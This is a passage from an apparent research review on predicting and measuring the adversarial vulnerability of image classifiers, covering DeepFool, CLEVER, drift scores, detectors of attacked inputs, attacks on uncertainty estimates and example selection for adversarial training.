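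Training can improve robustness to random changes while reducing robustness to adversarial attacks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained networks on random changes drawn from a distribution that favours damaging ones. Compared with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-100, their method raised a wide ResNet's survival rate under the strongest random noise from 59.0% to 67.1%, but lowered its accuracy under a PGD attack from 24.0% to 17.3%.

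They attribute the drop to a weighting that gives less importance to the most damaging examples, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest that it comes from the way the new method generates altered images. Adding the same weighting to ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18 left its accuracy under attack at 45.8%, while the new method scored 32.2% without the weighting and 32.5% with it. Whatever the cause, someone who chose between the two CIFAR-100 networks by testing them with random noise would pick the one that is easier to attack.

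## Predictors that use gradients or a short attack

A confidence score takes one forward pass through the target model, while a strong attack can take hundreds of forward and backward passes. Some predictors fall between the two because they compute a single gradient, take one attack step or run a short attack. They all measure local sensitivity, which confidence and the logit margin leave out. The predictor that needs the least computation is the first-order estimate of the input margin, which divides the predicted class's lead over a rival class by the dual norm of that lead's gradient. This estimate takes one forward and one backward pass if the runner-up is the only rival considered.

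### DeepFool

The first-order estimate is exact for a linear model, but deep networks have curved decision boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore repeat the estimate until the prediction flips. At each step, the method computes the lead g_j and its gradient for every rival class j, and picks the rival whose boundary seems closest. Under the ℓ2 distance, it then moves the image by

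−g_j(x) ∇g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖₂²,

which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear. The size of the total change is the estimated input margin. Unlike the first-order estimate, it is a true upper bound, because the network really does misclassify the final image.

DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps. With 2015 hardware, it took 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet, ten times as long as FGSM, but the changes it found were about 25 times smaller in ℓ2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method is greedy and doesn't always find the smallest change.

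Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found that the error can be large. DeepFool often goes too far and approaches the boundary at a slant, whereas the smallest change must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. The cosine of the angle between DeepFool's change and the perpendicular should be 1, but it averaged 0.21 for a wide ResNet. They added a step that projects the change onto the perpendicular. On a standard-trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, this cut the median change from 0.31 to 0.09 and raised the average number of gradient computations from 23 to 37. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the median fell from 1.36 to 0.80.

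DeepFool's changes were thus about 3.4 times too large for the first network and 1.7 times too large for the second. If the factor were the same for every image, DeepFool would still rank the images correctly. But neither paper reports a rank correlation between DeepFool's distances and those of a stronger attack, so DeepFool's accuracy as a predictor for individual images is unknown. Its overestimates may also explain part of the gap that Tsuzuku and colleagues found between DeepFool's changes and their local guaranteed distance.

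Curvature probably explains why the linear estimate is worse for standard-trained networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured how fast the gradient can change, relative to its length, in the most curved direction. The average was 74 per unit of ℓ2 distance for a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network and 1.7 for one trained on their attack. Multiplying these rates by typical input margins of 0.09 and 1.01 suggests that, between the image and the boundary, the gradient changes by at most about 6.7 times its length in the first network and 1.7 times in the second.

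### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER, a score that instead estimates a lower bound on the input margin. It builds on Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which divides the predicted class's lead over each other class by the steepest gradient of that lead within a distance R of the image. For a typical ImageNet network, finding that gradient would mean searching a space with 150,528 dimensions, so CLEVER estimates it from random samples.

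The method computes the gradient at 1,024 random points near the image and keeps the largest norm. It does this 500 times and fits a distribution to the 500 maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a reverse Weibull distribution,

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a,

where a is the largest value that can occur. The fitted a serves as the steepest gradient, and the score is the lead divided by a, or R if that is smaller. To cover every possible wrong answer, the method repeats all this for each rival class and takes the lowest score.

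CLEVER takes far more computation than an attack. On a ResNet-50, each batch of 1,024 gradients took 5.0 seconds, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for one image and one rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches are usually enough, but even 50 require 51,200 gradients, nearly 70 times as many as the strong attack in the first section. CLEVER is therefore useful only if it provides information that attacks don't.

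CLEVER is meant to give a lower bound on the change needed to flip an input, but attacks sometimes succeed with a smaller change. For ℓ2 attacks aimed at the least likely class, this happened on 4% of images for ResNet-50 and 25% for Inception-v3. It never happened under ℓ∞, but the scores were very loose. For ResNet-50, the average CLEVER estimate of the distance to the runner-up class was 0.001, while the attacks needed a change of 0.010.

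Because CLEVER's estimate is loose, it can also rank networks in the opposite order from an attack. Among four MNIST networks, a simple network with one hidden layer was the easiest to attack, with an average ℓ2 change of 1.113, compared with 1.500 for a convolutional network. But CLEVER gave the simple network a higher score, 0.819 against the convolutional network's 0.721. Weng and colleagues plot scores and attack distances for individual images but give no rank correlation.

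*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a more basic failure. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. This barely affects its predictions, but the rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. The network's CLEVER score then indicates extreme robustness, even if small changes flip its predictions. Replacing the vertical jumps with very steep ramps makes the function satisfy CLEVER's assumptions, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

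This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help to find them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients. That works if the operator knows which step hides the gradient. Goodfellow's other example, units so saturated that their gradients round to zero, is harder to notice, and CLEVER does not detect it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so gradient-based predictors can be wrong on some images even when a network passes simple checks. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes CLEVER in its original form, as an estimate from sampled gradients.

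### An exact answer in the wrong space

For one kind of network, part of the problem has an exact solution. A concept bottleneck model first converts an image into scores between 0 and 1 for attributes that a person can name, such as "has a curved beak". A second stage, usually linear, predicts the class from these scores. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied such a model with 312 attributes and 15 bird species. If attribute scores could take any value, the smallest change to them that flips the prediction would have length

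min_{j≠ŷ} g_j(c) / ‖w_ŷ − w_j‖₂,

where c is the list of scores and w_j the weights for species j. No search is necessary, and the formula is the same as for distances between features in the last layer of an ordinary network.

The published distances don't all fit this formula. Training with a penalty on small distances raised the average distance from 0.46 to more than 4,200. But each image has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so two images' scores can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. The model still classified 62% of images correctly, so it must have predicted different species for different images. Replacing one image's scores with those of an image predicted to be another species would flip the prediction with a change of at most 17.7, so the smallest changes can't average 4,200. One possible cause is the paper's solution for attacks that aim at a particular species, which forces all the other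 species into an exact tie just below the target and can take a much larger change than necessary.

Even a correct distance between attribute scores doesn't rank images by input margin, because an adversary changes pixels. Sridhar states a theorem that larger changes to the scores always need larger changes to the pixels, but it fails for a simple map. Suppose one score equals the first pixel value and another equals a tenth of the second. Changing the first score by 1 takes a pixel change of 1, while changing the second by only 0.5 takes a pixel change of 5.

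### What a short attack records

A short attack produces more information than whether the prediction flipped. Huang and colleagues use it to split the result into three parts. They take a correctly classified image, fix the runner-up as the rival and record four numbers:

- M, the logit margin on the unaltered image;
- L, the largest reduction in the margin that the gradient predicts within the attack budget, which is ε times the dual norm of the gradient;
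- D₁, the reduction that one FGSM-like step actually achieves;
- D_k, the largest reduction that k steps of PGD achieve, or D₁ if that is larger.

Dividing by L removes the arbitrary scale of the logits and gives

λ = M/L, κ = (L − D₁)/L, ρ = (D_k − D₁)/L.

Margin slack, λ, is a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary with the runner-up class, in units of the attack budget. One-step shortfall, κ, is how far a single attack step falls short of the linear prediction. Drift, ρ, is the further effect of the longer attack beyond that single step.

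The survival condition follows by substitution. The definitions give M = λL and D₁ = (1 − κ)L, so D_k = (1 − κ + ρ)L. The margin left after the attack is

M − D_k = L(λ + κ − 1 − ρ).

Since L is positive, the image keeps its lead over the runner-up exactly when

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0.

Two invented images show why the split could matter:

| | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin M | 3.0 | 3.0 |
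| Predicted reduction L | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reduction after one step | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Reduction after ten steps | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Margin slack λ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One-step shortfall κ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Drift ρ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| m after ten steps | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After ten steps, neither image's prediction has flipped, and both have the same m. The network behaves almost linearly on image D. On image C, the first step does much worse than predicted, and PGD compensates by finding a better direction. If 200 steps reduce C's margin by 3.2, its drift rises to 1.0, m falls to −0.1 and the prediction flips. In 600 saved attacks, nearly all the variation in drift came from movement at right angles to the original gradient (a Spearman correlation of 0.98), which a single gradient can't reveal.

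Margin slack takes one gradient to compute, and shortfall takes an additional forward pass. Drift requires running the short attack, so a predictor that uses it can estimate only whether a longer attack would succeed where the short one failed.

### Networks that fail under a longer attack

Huang and colleagues tested 42 pretrained encoders, networks that turn images into features. They trained a linear classifier on each for 100 ImageNet classes and attacked the same 994 images with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Each attack combined ten runs with different step sizes and starting points. Going from 10 to 200 PGD steps raised the total attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

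The longer attack cut survival from 60.1% to 8.4% on the transformer mentioned earlier, but by only 2.0 percentage points on another. Survival after ten steps did not predict which networks would drop most under the longer attack (Spearman correlation −0.006). Each network's median drift after ten steps had a correlation of 0.811 with the drop in survival. This correlation was 0.882 on 11 held-out networks and 0.819 under ℓ∞.

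Drift could help choose which networks to attack for longer. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 percentage points. The 11 networks with the highest drift were all among those 17, but only 5 of the 11 with the highest survival rates were. Choosing 11 at random would find 4.5 of the 17 on average.

The correlation is partly a product of how Huang and colleagues measure the loss. A network with a survival rate of 5% after ten steps can lose at most 5 percentage points, however fragile the remaining images are. When they instead measured the share of survivors that later failed, the correlation fell to 0.669. Resampling whole families of related networks gave a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95 for the main correlation, so its strength is uncertain. The correlation also weakened at larger budgets, falling to 0.39 under ℓ∞ at 1/255, where few images survived even the short attack.

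For four adversarially trained encoders, increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps flipped no additional images out of 3,432. Their median margin slack was 4 to 39 higher than that of matching standard-trained encoders. Most images were far from the decision boundary relative to the small attack budget, so this result doesn't show that 10 steps are enough at a budget of 8/255.

Lower drift alone doesn't make a network robust. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the Swin-B encoder in two ways. A method that makes the network more linear cut median drift by 1.02 but also cut margin slack by 0.60, and survival under a 50-step attack rose by 7.5 percentage points. Their own method, which reduces drift while protecting the slack, cut drift by only 0.54 but raised survival by 25.7 points.

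### Images that fail under a longer attack

The correlation of 0.811 compares networks, so it doesn't show that drift can pick out fragile images within one network. The study also tested predictions for individual images. Of 21,636 cases in which an image survived a ten-step attack on some network, 7,896 (36%) failed a 200-step attack. The score ρ − m, which is high for images with a lot of drift and little remaining margin, predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.824. Some of that accuracy arises simply because an image that barely survived a short attack is likely to fail a longer one.

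To separate drift from the remaining margin, Huang and colleagues compared images on one transformer with similar values of ρ − κ. Of the 12 images with low shortfall and low drift, like image D, 11 (91.7%) survived 200 steps, compared with 6 of the 18 (33.3%) with high values of both, like image C. Chance alone would produce such a large gap about once in 500 times, but with so few images the true rates could be very different. The matching was also loose. Margin slack could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the first group may have had more of it. The gap remained within two narrower ranges of slack, but these contained even fewer images.

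A larger comparison by Huang and colleagues had a similar result. On five networks, they took images that had survived a 200-step attack and attacked them with 500 steps. The prediction flipped for 79 of the 283 images with high shortfall and high drift, and for none of the 478 with low values of both. They didn't match these groups by remaining margin, so the result supports drift as a warning sign but doesn't show how much it improves prediction beyond using m alone.

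### What weak labels do to a predictor

Labeling inputs with an attack will always mark some attackable inputs as robust, and the figures from Huang and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their full record has 39,172 pairs of an image and a network. If the 21,636 pairs that survived the ten-step attack come from this record, and every pair flipped in ten steps would also be flipped in 200, then 45% of pairs are attackable in ten steps and 65% in 200. A predictor that perfectly reproduced the ten-step labels would miss 31% of the pairs attackable in 200 steps. Its F1 on the 200-step labels would be 0.82, barely above the 0.79 from flagging every pair.

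A trained predictor can also learn to repeat the attack's errors, as already noted for the classifiers trained on FGSM and FAB margins. For example, if PGD fails to flip images with a certain texture that a better attack would flip, a vulnerability classifier can learn to associate that texture with robustness and wrongly label those images robust.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared FAB with other attacks under ℓ2. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, FAB's median change was 0.81, close to the best attack's 0.80. On a robust MNIST network, FAB's median was 3.34, while another attack's was 1.26. An attack that gives good labels on one network can give badly wrong ones on another, even when both networks are robust.

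Because only the "robust" labels are in doubt, a researcher can keep the attackable labels and use extra computation on the inputs the attack failed to flip, starting with those that have high drift or little remaining margin. Researchers should at least test a predictor trained on labels from a short attack against labels from a much stronger one. If its score drops sharply, the predictor has probably learned the short attack's weaknesses.

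### Labels with a proof

Formal verification can confirm labels that attacks leave in doubt. If an attack flips an image with a change of 0.05, and a verifier proves that no change up to 0.035 does, the image is known to be robust at a threshold of 8/255 (about 0.031) and attackable at 0.06, but its label at 0.04 is still unknown. Labelling an image at one threshold takes one yes-or-no proof, while measuring its margin takes a series of them.

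Verification takes a lot of computation. Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that exact methods were practical only for very small networks, and large image networks were still a challenge in 2024 (see the first section). The annual competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe runs the tools on hardware of equal cost, and teams must choose their settings before the final test sets are public. These rules make the comparison fair, but the competition doesn't establish a single network size at which verification stops working. The running time also depends on the attack budget and on how the network was trained, so a researcher has to find out how many images a tool can finish on a particular network.

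Faster methods, such as the global Lipschitz bound of Tsuzuku and colleagues, can handle larger networks by proving weaker statements. But for an ordinary network, the distances that bound guaranteed were far smaller than the changes DeepFool found, so it would leave most images unlabelled at a wide range of thresholds.

Unfinished proofs can also bias a comparison. A verifier is likely to run out of time on images whose margins are close to the threshold, because the proof has little room for approximation there. Dropping those images inflates AUROC, as dropping any borderline inputs does. A fairer test would report the undecided images separately and calculate the highest and lowest AUROC they allow. On small networks, where few images remain undecided, the test could also use verified labels to measure how often each attack wrongly labels an image "robust", and to check whether a trained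 predictor errs on the same images.

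## When the input has already been manipulated

The predictors in the earlier sections score unaltered inputs, but the operator of a deployed system can't be sure that an input is unaltered. If someone has already attacked the image, the attack may also have raised the model's confidence, so a wrong and fragile prediction looks safe.

A perfect predictor of attackability would not have this problem. Suppose an adversary adds a change δ of size at most ε to an input x, and the prediction for x′ = x + δ differs from the one for x. Subtracting δ from x′ restores x and flips the prediction back, so

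d(x′) ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Every successful adversarial example within the budget is therefore attackable at that budget. A score that ranked all inputs, including altered ones, by input margin would flag these examples, but it would also flag unaltered inputs near the boundary. An attack can get past an uncertainty proxy only where the proxy and the input margin disagree. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well the two agree on unaltered test images, and that agreement may not hold for images an adversary has constructed.

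### Where the attack stops

Once an attack crosses the decision boundary, the wrong class takes the lead, and the lead grows as the attack continues. Image A, from the section on confidence, had a logit margin of 4 and a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 400. If the two-class model were exactly linear around it, an attack would have these effects:

| Size of the change (ℓ∞) | Predicted class | Logit margin | Confidence |
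|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 2/255 | original | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.0101 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 4/255 | wrong | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 8/255 | wrong | 8.5 | 0.9998 |

Flagging every input with confidence below 0.9 would catch the attack that stops just past the decision boundary but miss the two that go further.

FAB, the attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used to measure input margins, stops just past the boundary. In the 30 networks where the logit margin worked well, the 99th percentile of the adversarial examples' logit margins was between 0.01 and 1.64. This was always below the network's own detection threshold, which would therefore flag at least 99% of these examples. The closest case was a 99th percentile of 1.32 against a threshold of 2.02. This result is almost guaranteed, because logit margins are near zero close to the boundary in any network whose outputs change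 smoothly. It is therefore little evidence about how well the thresholds would detect attacks that continue further past the boundary.

PGD usually continues after the label flips. Kalita and Singh ran ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, on 14 published CIFAR-10 networks. They measured how well confidence separated unaltered images from attacked ones, treating low confidence as a sign of attack. The AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image therefore had higher confidence than the unaltered one in about 98% of pairs. An operator could detect these particular attacks almost perfectly by flagging unusually high confidence, but an adversary could evade that rule by stopping earlier.

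The two studies also used different networks. Ngnawé and colleagues used adversarially trained ones, while Kalita and Singh don't describe theirs that way. This could matter because the same attack gives the wrong class a smaller lead on a less sensitive network. For example, if a linear model has a logit margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 50, an attack at 8/255 would give the wrong class a lead of only 0.57, below all 30 detection thresholds. The logit margin might therefore detect even full-budget PGD on many adversarially trained networks, but neither study tested this.

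In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that an attack's stopping point matters, because they tested attacks of increasing size on the same networks. They measured uncertainty by how much predictions varied across an ensemble, or across repeated runs of one network with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). When an attack aimed for a wrong class, uncertainty rose as the prediction came close to flipping, then fell as the attack pushed further into the new class.

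### Checking whether a prediction is stable

Since an attack can control a single output, another approach is to alter the received image slightly and see whether the prediction survives. Kalita and Singh make six mildly altered copies, by rotating the image two degrees, raising its brightness or contrast by 10%, blurring it, adding faint noise or compressing it as a JPEG. Their consistency score is

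C = ½S + ½(1 − D),

where S is the share of copies that keep the predicted class and D is the average absolute change in confidence. If five of six copies keep the class and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, C is 0.89. The check resembles DeepRobust-B from the section on natural changes, but the alterations are milder and the score includes confidence.

Although consistency is worse than confidence at finding misclassified images, as noted earlier, Kalita and Singh predicted before running the attacks that it would be better at detecting attacked ones, and it was in all 42 runs. These are the AUROCs for separating unaltered from attacked images:

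| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Feature displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Feature displacement is the best score at every budget. It measures how far the mild changes move an image's features, which are the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are compared with the training classes, and needs no altered copies. It improves as the budget grows, probably because stronger attacks produce more unusual features. Consistency gets worse, perhaps because images deep inside the wrong class more often keep the same prediction after a mild change.

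Kalita and Singh's explanation is that smoothing partly undoes the attack. An adversarial change depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, which blurring can disrupt. Faint random noise leaves the pattern in place, which would explain why the noise-only version fails.

Ordinary noise can also make a network's confidence misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38, and consistency achieved an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin when ranking errors. However, adding the consistency measures to a classifier that already used confidence improved its AUROC by only 0.009 when its training data contained no corrupted images. An operator would need labelled examples of similar noise to benefit much from combining consistency with confidence.

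Another way to test stability is to cover part of the image. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a mask across the image and average the predictive entropy over all mask positions. On CIFAR-10, confidence fluctuated more for adversarial images than for the originals. Their detector's accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached at most 96.5%. Guessing would give 50% on equal numbers of adversarial and original images, so 62% is a modest improvement.

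### An attacker who knows about the check

These tests used attacks designed only to change the prediction. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and also tries to evade it. Ledda and colleagues recount an early example, in which a detector based on Monte Carlo dropout identified 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also reduced the variance the detector measured. It succeeded 98% of the time, though it needed notably larger changes to the images.

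Kalita and Singh tested their own score in a similar way on four of the networks. Their adaptive attack maximises

L(x′) = CE(x′, y) − λ·I(x′),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for the true class y, and I measures how much the prediction for x′ changes under the six mild alterations. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about stability. After 20 steps, the results were:

| Budget | λ | Predictions changed | AUROC of consistency |
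|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

More than 90% of the attacks behind the AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.05 left the predicted class unchanged. They mostly made the prediction more stable, so these AUROCs don't show complete evasion. The middle setting, 8/255, is a greater threat because the attacker still changed 86% of predictions while detection fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

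Even 0.67 may understate how well the score detects successful attacks. If the AUROC includes failed attacks, and those score like unaltered images, the AUROC for successful attacks alone would be about 0.74 at 4/255 and 0.70 at 8/255. Among attacked images, consistency also separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at every setting, so it was hard for an attack to change a prediction and also keep it stable.

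Kalita and Singh tried one objective with three weights, and they warn that this trade-off may not hold against a stronger objective. An attacker who needs only one successful image could also run the attack with many weights and submit whichever result changes the class and passes the check, and average success rates don't measure how often this would work.

A vulnerability classifier offers an attacker a similar target. The pseudo-margin of Ngnawé and colleagues, for example, is a small neural network that reads the target model's features, so an attacker with access to both can compute gradients through them. The attack could maximise

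CE(x′, y) + μ·m(x′),

where m is the pseudo-margin and μ its weight. Any successful result within the budget would have an input margin of at most ε, so a high pseudo-margin would always be an error. Ngnawé and colleagues report no such test and leave specially crafted inputs to future work. They trained the pseudo-margin only on unaltered images, so its good results on ordinary test images are little reason to expect it to resist this attack. The classifiers of Raina and Gales read the encodings of three other networks, and an attacker would have to control those as well. That could make evasion harder, particularly for someone who doesn't know which networks the operator uses.

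### Changing the uncertainty without changing the class

An adversary can also attack the uncertainty estimate without changing the predicted class, so accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with the first attack of this kind. Their attack targets a system that rejects uncertain predictions. It lowers confidence when the model is right and raises it when the model is wrong.

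That attack requires knowing which predictions are correct, but the 2023 attacks by Ledda and colleagues don't, because they reduce uncertainty on every image. The most effective one pushes each image further towards the class the model already predicts. On CIFAR-10 it greatly reduced both entropy and the variation between predictions, with no loss of accuracy. Ensembles of five networks were the least robust of the methods tested. At 8/255, the variance between their predictions fell to the order of one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout.

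The score can still be right about the altered image after these attacks. In a linear two-class model, the most efficient change of size ε in the direction of the predicted class increases the input margin by exactly ε, so the higher confidence correctly indicates that the altered image is harder to flip. But the operator learns nothing about the original, which was closer to the boundary, and a wrong prediction that would have gone to a human reviewer may now pass. The opposite attack moves images towards the boundary and could overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms. Ledda and colleagues measured changes in uncertainty but not in input margins, so it is unclear how far the linear result holds for deep networks.

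Adversarial training makes uncertainty estimates harder to manipulate, but an attacker can still change them considerably. In their 2024 study, Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained networks to both raise and lower their entropy, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each image, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks could produce. They set aside the result for one CIFAR-10 network because its gradients may have made the attack unreliable. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92, or 15% to 40% of the largest possible entropy for ten classes. For the eight ImageNet networks, it was between 1.35 and 2.27, or 20% to 33% of the maximum.

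Part of their explanation is that adversarial training makes models less confident. In a simplified two-class analysis, if the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the model's output by β, the best output under attack is

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model should output 0.74 instead of 0.9. Ledda and colleagues argue that higher initial entropy makes it harder for an attacker to bring entropy down to a given low value. But it also leaves more room for entropy to fall, so the measured ranges are better evidence than this argument. Their argument that adversarial training helps against attacks that raise entropy is stronger, because with two classes entropy is highest on the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach.

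They didn't attack any standard-trained networks in 2024, so the comparison relies on their 2023 results. There, attacks on images from unfamiliar classes made standard-trained networks more certain about those images than about familiar ones. In a similar test on six robust networks, entropy separated unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 before the attack. Attacking the unfamiliar images at 8/255 lowered the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks and to 0.35 for the sixth, a ranking as badly wrong as in the 2023 study.

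That sixth network, from Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, also had the largest entropy range of the CIFAR-10 networks, at 0.92. It is one of the two networks on which the logit margin failed to rank unaltered images reliably. The two results plausibly share a cause, since high sensitivity around some images would both weaken the ranking and help an attacker change the output. One network can't establish the link, but running the same attacks on the other network, from MMA training, would be a simple further test.

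## Using the predictions to choose training examples

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it attacks every training image, usually afresh in each epoch. With ten-step PGD, the network runs forward and backward ten times to build an altered image and once more to learn from it, so each image takes 11 passes instead of one. Using a vulnerability score to choose a fraction ρ of the images to attack, and leaving the rest unaltered, could reduce this. Each image would then take an average of 10ρ + 1 passes, or 3.5 at ρ = 0.25, plus the computation needed for the score.

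Training can also use a score to weight the images, so that those nearest the decision boundary count more in the loss. The usual argument is that even a large network can't fit every attacked image, so training should emphasize the ones an adversary could flip. Weighting saves no computation if training still attacks every image, but researchers tried it first, and its failures are relevant to selection.

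### Early proposals: more weight for vulnerable images

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, weighted each attacked image by exp(−α·m), where m is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. With α = 2, the weight ranges from 0.14 for an image the network still classifies correctly with full confidence to 7.4 for one it misclassifies with full confidence.

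To simulate an adversary who prefers vulnerable images, they applied the same kind of weights to the test images. On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, adding their weights to TRADES raised this weighted accuracy from 19.8% to 23.6%, but raised unweighted accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.1%. The weighted figures are low partly because the test weights depend on which attacks succeeded, with every misclassified image weighted above 1 and every correctly classified one below 1.

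*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which estimates the distance to the boundary by counting attack steps. If an image keeps its correct class for k of K PGD steps, its weight before normalisation is

w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2k/K))],

where λ shifts the curve. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that survives two steps has a weight of 0.998 and one that survives eight has a weight of 0.002, so the second has almost no influence on training. The weights start only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training, because distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned to classify.

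For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the GAIRAT paper reported 53.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack but multiplied the logits by 10 before the softmax when computing the attack's gradients. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same change made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training, whose worst result remained 46.7%. GAIRAT had therefore made the network easier to attack than ordinary adversarial training did, while making the standard attack less effective. The original paper acknowledges that GAIRAT can't perform equally well against all attacks.

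Kim, Tack and colleagues, in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training* (2021), observed that earlier weighting methods left more attacked images with high entropy, and that a targeted attack could easily flip the labels of these images. They instead weighted each attacked image in proportion to its entropy. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* compares these methods under AutoAttack at 8/255, using the same type of ResNet-18 for each. MAIL, the third weighting method in the table, calculates weights from the same difference in probabilities that Zeng and colleagues use, but with a different formula.

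| Basis of the weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | 48.0% | 23.7% | 45.6% |
| Attack steps survived (GAIRAT) | 37.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Difference in probabilities (MAIL) | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.2% |
| Entropy | 48.2% | 23.5% | 47.6% |

Entropy weights helped on SVHN and made little difference elsewhere, while the other two methods did considerable harm. The paper attributes the harm to the near-zero logit margins described earlier: giving easy images less weight lowered their margins without raising those of difficult images.

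Concentrating on vulnerable images can still help if the other images keep their full weight. The same paper applies a stricter loss to the 40% of CIFAR-10 images in each batch with the smallest logit margins after attack, and leaves the loss on the others unchanged. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4%. Applying the stricter loss to every image worked less well. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) also reports better results than existing methods from regularising vulnerable images more strongly.

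All the weights in the table depend on the attacked image, so they can't be used to choose which images to attack. Entropy on the unaltered image can be used for this, but it may be less informative. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compared weights based on each kind of entropy when training a network to learn from a larger robust one. The network being trained became more robust when the weights used the larger network's entropy on attacked images rather than on unaltered ones.

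### Attacking only part of the training set

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) chooses a subset by attacking every image once with a simple attack to find the vulnerable ones. It then applies adversarial training only to those, and reports comparable accuracy in less time.

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) used entropy instead in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*. They first trained an ordinary network and averaged the entropy of its predictions for each image over the training epochs. They then trained a second network, attacking only the images with the highest average entropy. Attacking half the training set recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class version of ImageNet. High-entropy images tended to be more useful to attack than low-entropy ones, but this advantage shrank on more complex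 datasets.

Raina and Gales compared entropy with a vulnerability classifier for choosing training examples. They further trained their CIFAR-10 wide ResNet on adversarial examples made from part of the 10,000 images they had held out, chosen at random, by the wide ResNet's own entropy, or by the vulnerability classifier. They measured the fooling rate on the test images under PGD at a budget of 0.03. Selection by the classifier gave the lowest fooling rate at every fraction of images tested, and making adversarial examples from 40% of the images was enough for competitive robustness. They show these results only as a graph.

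The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on the same 10,000 held-out images it chose from, using their FGSM margins on three other networks, while entropy used no attack results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would choose among new images. It also overstates the saving, because measuring those margins required attacking every image, though only with a one-step attack.

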